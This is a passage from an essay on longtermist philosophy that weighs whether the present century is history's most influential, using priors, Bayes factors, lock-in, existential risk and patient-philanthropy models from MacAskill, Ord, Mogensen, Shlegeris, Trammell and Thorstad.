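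After a plateau, governments would no longer have to deal with a new weapon or ideology before they had understood the last one. Courts and schools could catch up with technology. Philosophers could also keep working on questions about how to treat other minds, because an end to technological progress wouldn't make those questions unanswerable.

This fits MacAskill's 2020 view that altruists might want to spend much of their savings once growth in knowledge levels off. He hoped our descendants would look back at us as we look back at medieval people, and wonder how we could have been so wrong.

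The hope depends on people still being able to change what has been settled. Suppose society has made a serious moral mistake, and each century there is a 5% chance that people correct it and a 1% chance that someone makes it permanent. Correction would come first about five times out of six. If the chance of lock-in were also 5%, correction would come first only half the time. A long plateau therefore helps only if people are more likely to correct a mistake than to make it permanent.

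Enforcement could make correction less likely even if no one further decided to lock anything in. Forethought argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opponents. A dictator would not have to listen to anyone, and citizens designed to agree with the government would have no objections to raise.

People might therefore need to protect an open society deliberately. Karnofsky describes a future he calls true dynamism, in which specific safeguards prevent both lock-in by governments and endless competition, perhaps by requiring some diversity or even randomness. He argues that if events this century determined whether such a future was possible, this might still be the most important century, even though later people would make enormous choices of their own.

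But those safeguards would need to last. A world that agreed never to let one group take permanent control might have to give some institution the power to enforce the agreement, perhaps using the same kind of AGI that a dictator would want. Forethought warns that even a commitment to a few minimal moral rules could lead to much more extensive lock-in over time. The rules would have to be strong enough to stop a would-be dictator while leaving later generations free to change almost everything else.

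## How to weigh this century against later ones

Nobody can measure the influence of a century that has not happened yet. To compare this century with later ones, we first have to estimate how likely it is, before considering the evidence about growth, AI and lock-in, that people alive now are unusually influential. Then we have to decide how much that evidence should change the estimate. We also have to ask whether a later era could use anything we leave to it.

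### The base-rate argument

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence. MacAskill sets his prior with Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the group you belong to. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot with no evidence of how funny they are would put their chance of being among the hundred funniest people there at 100 in 5.4 million.

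He applies the same rule to influence. Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and if a billion people live in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If humanity settles one in every thousand stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each as on Earth, the total rises to a trillion trillion. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is still one in a hundred million.

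Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people are right to believe the order they see. But if the cards came out in perfect order, suit by suit, they would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. MacAskill thinks the hinge hypothesis is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning would easily explain why people believe it. People notice what is happening around them more than what might happen in 500 years, and those who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger. He mentions Li Si, a Chinese philosopher who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

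A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the number of times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. According to MacAskill, a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would require a factor of about 10 million. He doubts that informal arguments about AI and extinction, which few outside critics had examined, could be that strong.

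Strong evidence can overcome a very low prior. A glance at a shuffled pack of cards can overcome odds of 10^68 to one, because people rarely misread a whole pack. How strongly our century's appearance suggests that it is the hinge therefore depends on how often people would think they lived at the hinge when they did not. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill guesses that at least one century in a hundred would have looked like the hinge to the people in it, and lists the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars among the candidates. If so, our century's looking like the hinge has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise his prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

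### Mogensen's correction

The calculation assumes that a vast number of people are still to come. If we allow that the future may be short, as Mogensen does, the prior changes enormously.

Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to average 1/N over all the possible futures, which gives E(1/N). This can be very different from 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average population. Suppose N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. Then E(1/N) is the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000, or about 5%, while 1/E(N) is 1/505, or about 0.2%.

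Mogensen supposes that humanity has a 10% chance of ending with the 7.7 billion people now alive. If it did, N would be 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

The correction is sound, but nearly all of the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. MacAskill explained in an edit to his 2019 post that he was assessing the joint claim that we live at the most influential time *and* have an enormous future ahead of us. The prior for the joint claim is still tiny, and people who believe in the time of perils or value lock-in do think that claim will probably prove true if we act wisely.

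Someone deciding whether to save can't ignore the short futures, though, because money left to a generation that never lives does no good. It also matters whether we count people or centuries. Only a million of the 7.7 billion people alive can be in the top million, which keeps Mogensen's figure low. If we ask which remaining century is the most influential, a 10% chance that this one is the last means at least a 10% chance that it is also the most influential. But if people could do nothing to prevent the extinction, being the most influential remaining century would mean very little.

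### Ord's prior

Toby Ord replied to the 2019 post that a prior should favor early centuries, because an extinction or a permanent lock-in rules out any later event of this kind. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of such an event, provided none has happened already. The chance that the first one happens in this century is 1%, compared with 0.37% for the hundredth century from now and about 0.00004% for the thousandth.

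When nobody knows the chance of an event per century, Ord starts from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if the event hasn't happened yet, the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord would rather measure history in lives than in years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different starting assumption that he prefers. He thinks the available evidence could easily push it above 10%.

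MacAskill replied that Ord had estimated the chance that a decisive event happens this century, whereas his own question was how likely we are to be the most influential people. Laplace's rule gives strange results for MacAskill's question. It would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. The rule's answer also depends on whether one starts counting at the industrial revolution, the origin of our species or the origin of mammals.

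Ord said he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, but would use it for events that can't happen twice, such as extinction. He also thought MacAskill's prior proved too much. If humanity were going to end next century, nobody would be surprised to learn that this century or the next was the most influential. A near-zero prior for influence therefore implies a near-zero chance of extinction or lock-in, which seems too confident a conclusion to draw from general principles alone.

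MacAskill agreed that early people are more likely to be influential, but wanted to treat this as evidence instead of building it into the prior. Both methods should give the same final probability as long as nobody counts the same consideration twice. MacAskill and Ord still disagree about how quickly the probability should fall from one century to the next, which greatly affects the result. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise Ord's prior of 5% to 84%, but would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 0.1%. Another commenter averaged several simple patterns that influence might follow, and got a probability of more than 50% that the most influential century is in the past and about 2% that it is one of the next ten.

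### The surprise of living early

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that the real coincidence is that we live so early. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in 10 trillion. Anyone who expects such a long future has already accepted that coincidence. If about a tenth of those early people are alive today, living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as living early.

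This works only if the most influential century is in the early period. Shlegeris finds that plausible because, like Parfit, he thinks humanity is most vulnerable while it lives on one planet.

In his view, people who can't accept the coincidence should doubt that we are early rather than doubt that early people are influential. The future may be short, or we may live in a simulation, a possibility MacAskill also raised in 2019. Later people might simulate the decisive period of their history many times, in which case most people who seem to live in that period would be simulated. MacAskill was more inclined to conclude that some of the arguments for living at the hinge are weak.

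Shlegeris also uses the base-rate argument against saving. If money can grow for thousands of years, people who can invest now have far better opportunities to do good than almost anyone else who will ever live, and that claim is just as suspicious as the claim that we live at the hinge. MacAskill doesn't contradict himself, because his definition of influence excludes investment. But if we reject claims that we are special, we should also be suspicious of the case for saving.

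### What fast growth adds

If we spread MacAskill's 10% for the period of fast growth evenly over that period's hundred centuries, this century has a 0.1% chance of being the hinge. That is still 10,000 times the chance it would have if civilization lasted a billion years and we spread the probability evenly over all its centuries.

Raising the probability that this century is the most hinge-like from 0.1% to 10% would take another Bayes factor of about 100. Fast growth can't provide it, because the other ninety-nine centuries would be growing fast too. We need a reason to think this century is different, and the best candidate is that AI will cause an explosion that uses up most of the remaining growth before 2100. Fast growth would then end with this century instead of lasting another ninety-nine.

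Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of such an explosion. This century gets the whole 10% if the explosion happens and 0.1% if it doesn't, so the weighted average is 3.4%. The table also shows the result for someone who gives 50% to the period of fast growth instead of 10%.

| Chance that an explosion ends fast growth by 2100 | If the fast-growth period gets 10% | If the fast-growth period gets 50% |
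|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| One in three | 3.4% | 17% |
| Two in three | 6.7% | 34% |

The chance of an explosion this century should be the chance that the research feedback loop starts and technology reaches its physical limits before the century ends. Karnofsky's estimate of two-thirds covers only the arrival, by 2100, of AI that could transform the world, and an explosion that began this century could still end in the next.

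Short feedback loops between technology and society could also make this century stand out, if later centuries have longer ones. A gradual slowdown in growth would also favor this century. If growth halves every century, half of all the growth still to come will happen in this one, so this century would get half of the 10%, or 5%. But this assumes that nobody restarts growth later.

### Whether a later era could use our resources

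Even if a later century would be more influential, resources we save for it are useful only if humanity survives until then, the important choices are still open, and the resources reach someone who will use them well. We can write the value of waiting, compared with acting now, as a product:

S × O × D × G × I

Waiting is better if S × O × D × G × I is greater than 1. S is the chance that humanity survives, O is the chance that the choices are still open if it does, and D is the chance that the resources then reach the right people. G is the factor by which the resources have grown, and I is a later person's influence per unit of resources divided by ours. If influence depends on a donor's share of the world's resources, G should measure growth in that share.

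Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. If that is the only risk and the fund doesn't grow, then S is 5/6, and waiting is better if later people have more than 1.2 times our influence. That threshold is easy to exceed if they know much more than we do.

*High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, lists two older estimates. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. At that level of risk, later people would need only 1.23 times our influence to make waiting worthwhile. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilization would collapse by 2100. If a collapse made saved resources useless, later people would need twice our influence. Shlegeris reports that MacAskill put the existential risk of the next century below 1%, in which case 1.01 times our influence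 would be enough. These are personal judgments about different kinds of disaster, and all of them predate ChatGPT. But at any of these levels, the risk of catastrophe by itself doesn't rule out waiting.

Several moderate risks are more serious in combination. Suppose that humanity has a 5/6 chance of surviving the next century, that the important choices then have a 2/3 chance of still being open, and that a donor's fund has a 1/2 chance of reaching people who share the donor's aims. The chance of all three is 0.28, so later people would need 3.6 times our influence for saving the money to match spending it now. If the fund's share of the economy grew by 1% a year over that century, the share would be 2.7 times as large, and later people would need only 1.33 times our influence.

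Ord's existential catastrophes include some kinds of lock-in, such as a permanent takeover by AI. To avoid counting the same event twice, O should cover only futures in which those catastrophes haven't happened.

### Returns on saving

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) studies how a donor should divide money between spending now and investing for later. In its basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and a scale factor for the opportunities available. MacAskill calls this scale factor "influence".

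In Trammell's model, the risk of losing the opportunity altogether is a separate term, a yearly discount rate written δ (delta). *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three main ways saved resources could become worthless: existential catastrophe, expropriation (someone seizes the money) and value drift (the people managing it stop sharing the donor's aims). MacAskill would add lock-in. The post *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* objects that he declines to discuss the risk of extinction and lock-in merely because Trammell's model puts it in a different term. Someone deciding whether to spend or save money has to consider both terms together.

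Suppose the fund earns one percentage point more than the economy grows, and each year there is a 1% chance of losing the opportunity to do any good with it. After 200 years, the fund's share of the economy is 7.3 times as large, but there is only a 13% chance that the opportunity remains. The expected result is 0.98 times the original share, so the risk has cancelled the gain in share.

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk, spread evenly over a century, is only about 0.18% a year, so lock-in, expropriation and value drift would have to contribute the other 0.8 percentage points. Value drift may be the hardest to control, since every generation of managers has to choose successors who agree with the donor.

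The extra return is uncertain too. MacAskill relies on the economist Thomas Piketty for the claim that returns on investment exceed economic growth, but this could stop being true during a growth explosion. If the economy began to double every year, a fund that still earned 5% would lose almost half its share of the economy each year. A fund that owned the right AI companies might do very well, but the donor would have to choose them before everyone else saw their value.

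Saving also isn't all or nothing. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula, based on work by the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928, for the share of a fund to spend each year:

(ηi − i + δ) / η

Here i is the return on investment, and η measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. When η is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and the formula reduces to δ. A donor who sees a 1% yearly risk of losing the opportunity should then spend 1% of the fund each year. If η is 2 and the return is 5%, the same donor should spend 3%.

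The formula assumes that influence stays constant. When η is 1, an era in which the same spending does ten times as much good should get ten times as much of the fund, measured in today's money. So even someone who thinks the hinge is probably now, or probably in 2300, should spend part of the fund now and save part for later.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* questions why the donor should do the saving. Poor people who received $10 billion today could invest it themselves, and at 7% a year they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126. If they would rather spend it, perhaps the donor should respect that. But people may care less about their distant descendants than a longtermist does. The objection is also weaker for money meant to prevent extinction or shape a lock-in, because most of the beneficiaries have not been born and can't decide when to spend it.

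### If the risk never falls

So far, the risk of catastrophe has counted only as a reason not to wait. It could also make the present more influential, if people alive now can reduce it. But Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that reducing the risk can be *less* valuable when the risk is high, unless the danger will soon pass.

He starts from a simple model by Ord, which *High risk, low reward* sets out in full. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

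Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, the action raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries (this one and an expected four more), so the action is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving is worth fifty centuries, so the action is again worth a tenth of a century. The values are equal because a higher risk makes the action more likely to save the future but also makes the expected future proportionally shorter.

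If people can instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, acting is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points adds 0.5 centuries of value when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005 centuries when it is 20%. Even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would add only about 0.56 centuries of value.

The difference is larger if each century is worth more than the last. Suppose a century's value rises with the square of time, so that the hundredth century is worth 10,000 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times as much as this century itself if the risk is always 20%, but almost 50,000 times as much if it is always 0.2%.

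A permanently high risk of extinction also weakens the case for waiting. If one civilization in six died out every century, only 16% would last a thousand years. In the simple model, though, every century that civilization reaches has the same influence, because cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same in each. The only advantage of people in this century is that they certainly exist. If the risk were 20% per century, people a century from now would need 1.25 times our influence to make up for the chance that they never exist.

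The time of perils changes this, because surviving a few dangerous centuries leads to a long, safe future. The table assumes a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.1 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 16 centuries |
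| 1 century | 20 centuries |

The danger must therefore end soon, and the risk must then be very low. But a dangerous period of several centuries doesn't favor the first of them. If it lasts ten centuries, people in the tenth will be in the position described in the bottom row, with about seven times our influence. The chance that anyone will reach that century is only 13%, which almost exactly cancels the advantage. Growth in savings or knowledge would then be enough to make waiting better, and a modest risk of lock-in or value drift enough to make acting now better.

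Thorstad thinks that arguments for a short time of perils are too weak unless they appeal to AI. Ord's estimates make AI the largest danger this century, and sufficiently advanced AI might also help prevent wars and engineered pandemics afterwards. If it did both, the dangerous period could be very short, and this century would look much more like the bottom row of the table. The case for this century would then depend on AI both raising the danger to its peak and ending it.

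Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the simple model to more complicated patterns of risk and to actions whose effects last for different lengths of time. The simple model treats every catastrophe as extinction, but someone who influenced a lock-in might change how good each later century is without changing how many there are. A permanently high risk would lower the stakes of influencing a lock-in as well. Doubling the value of all later centuries adds 999 centuries' worth of value if the risk per century is 0.1%, but only four if it is 20%.
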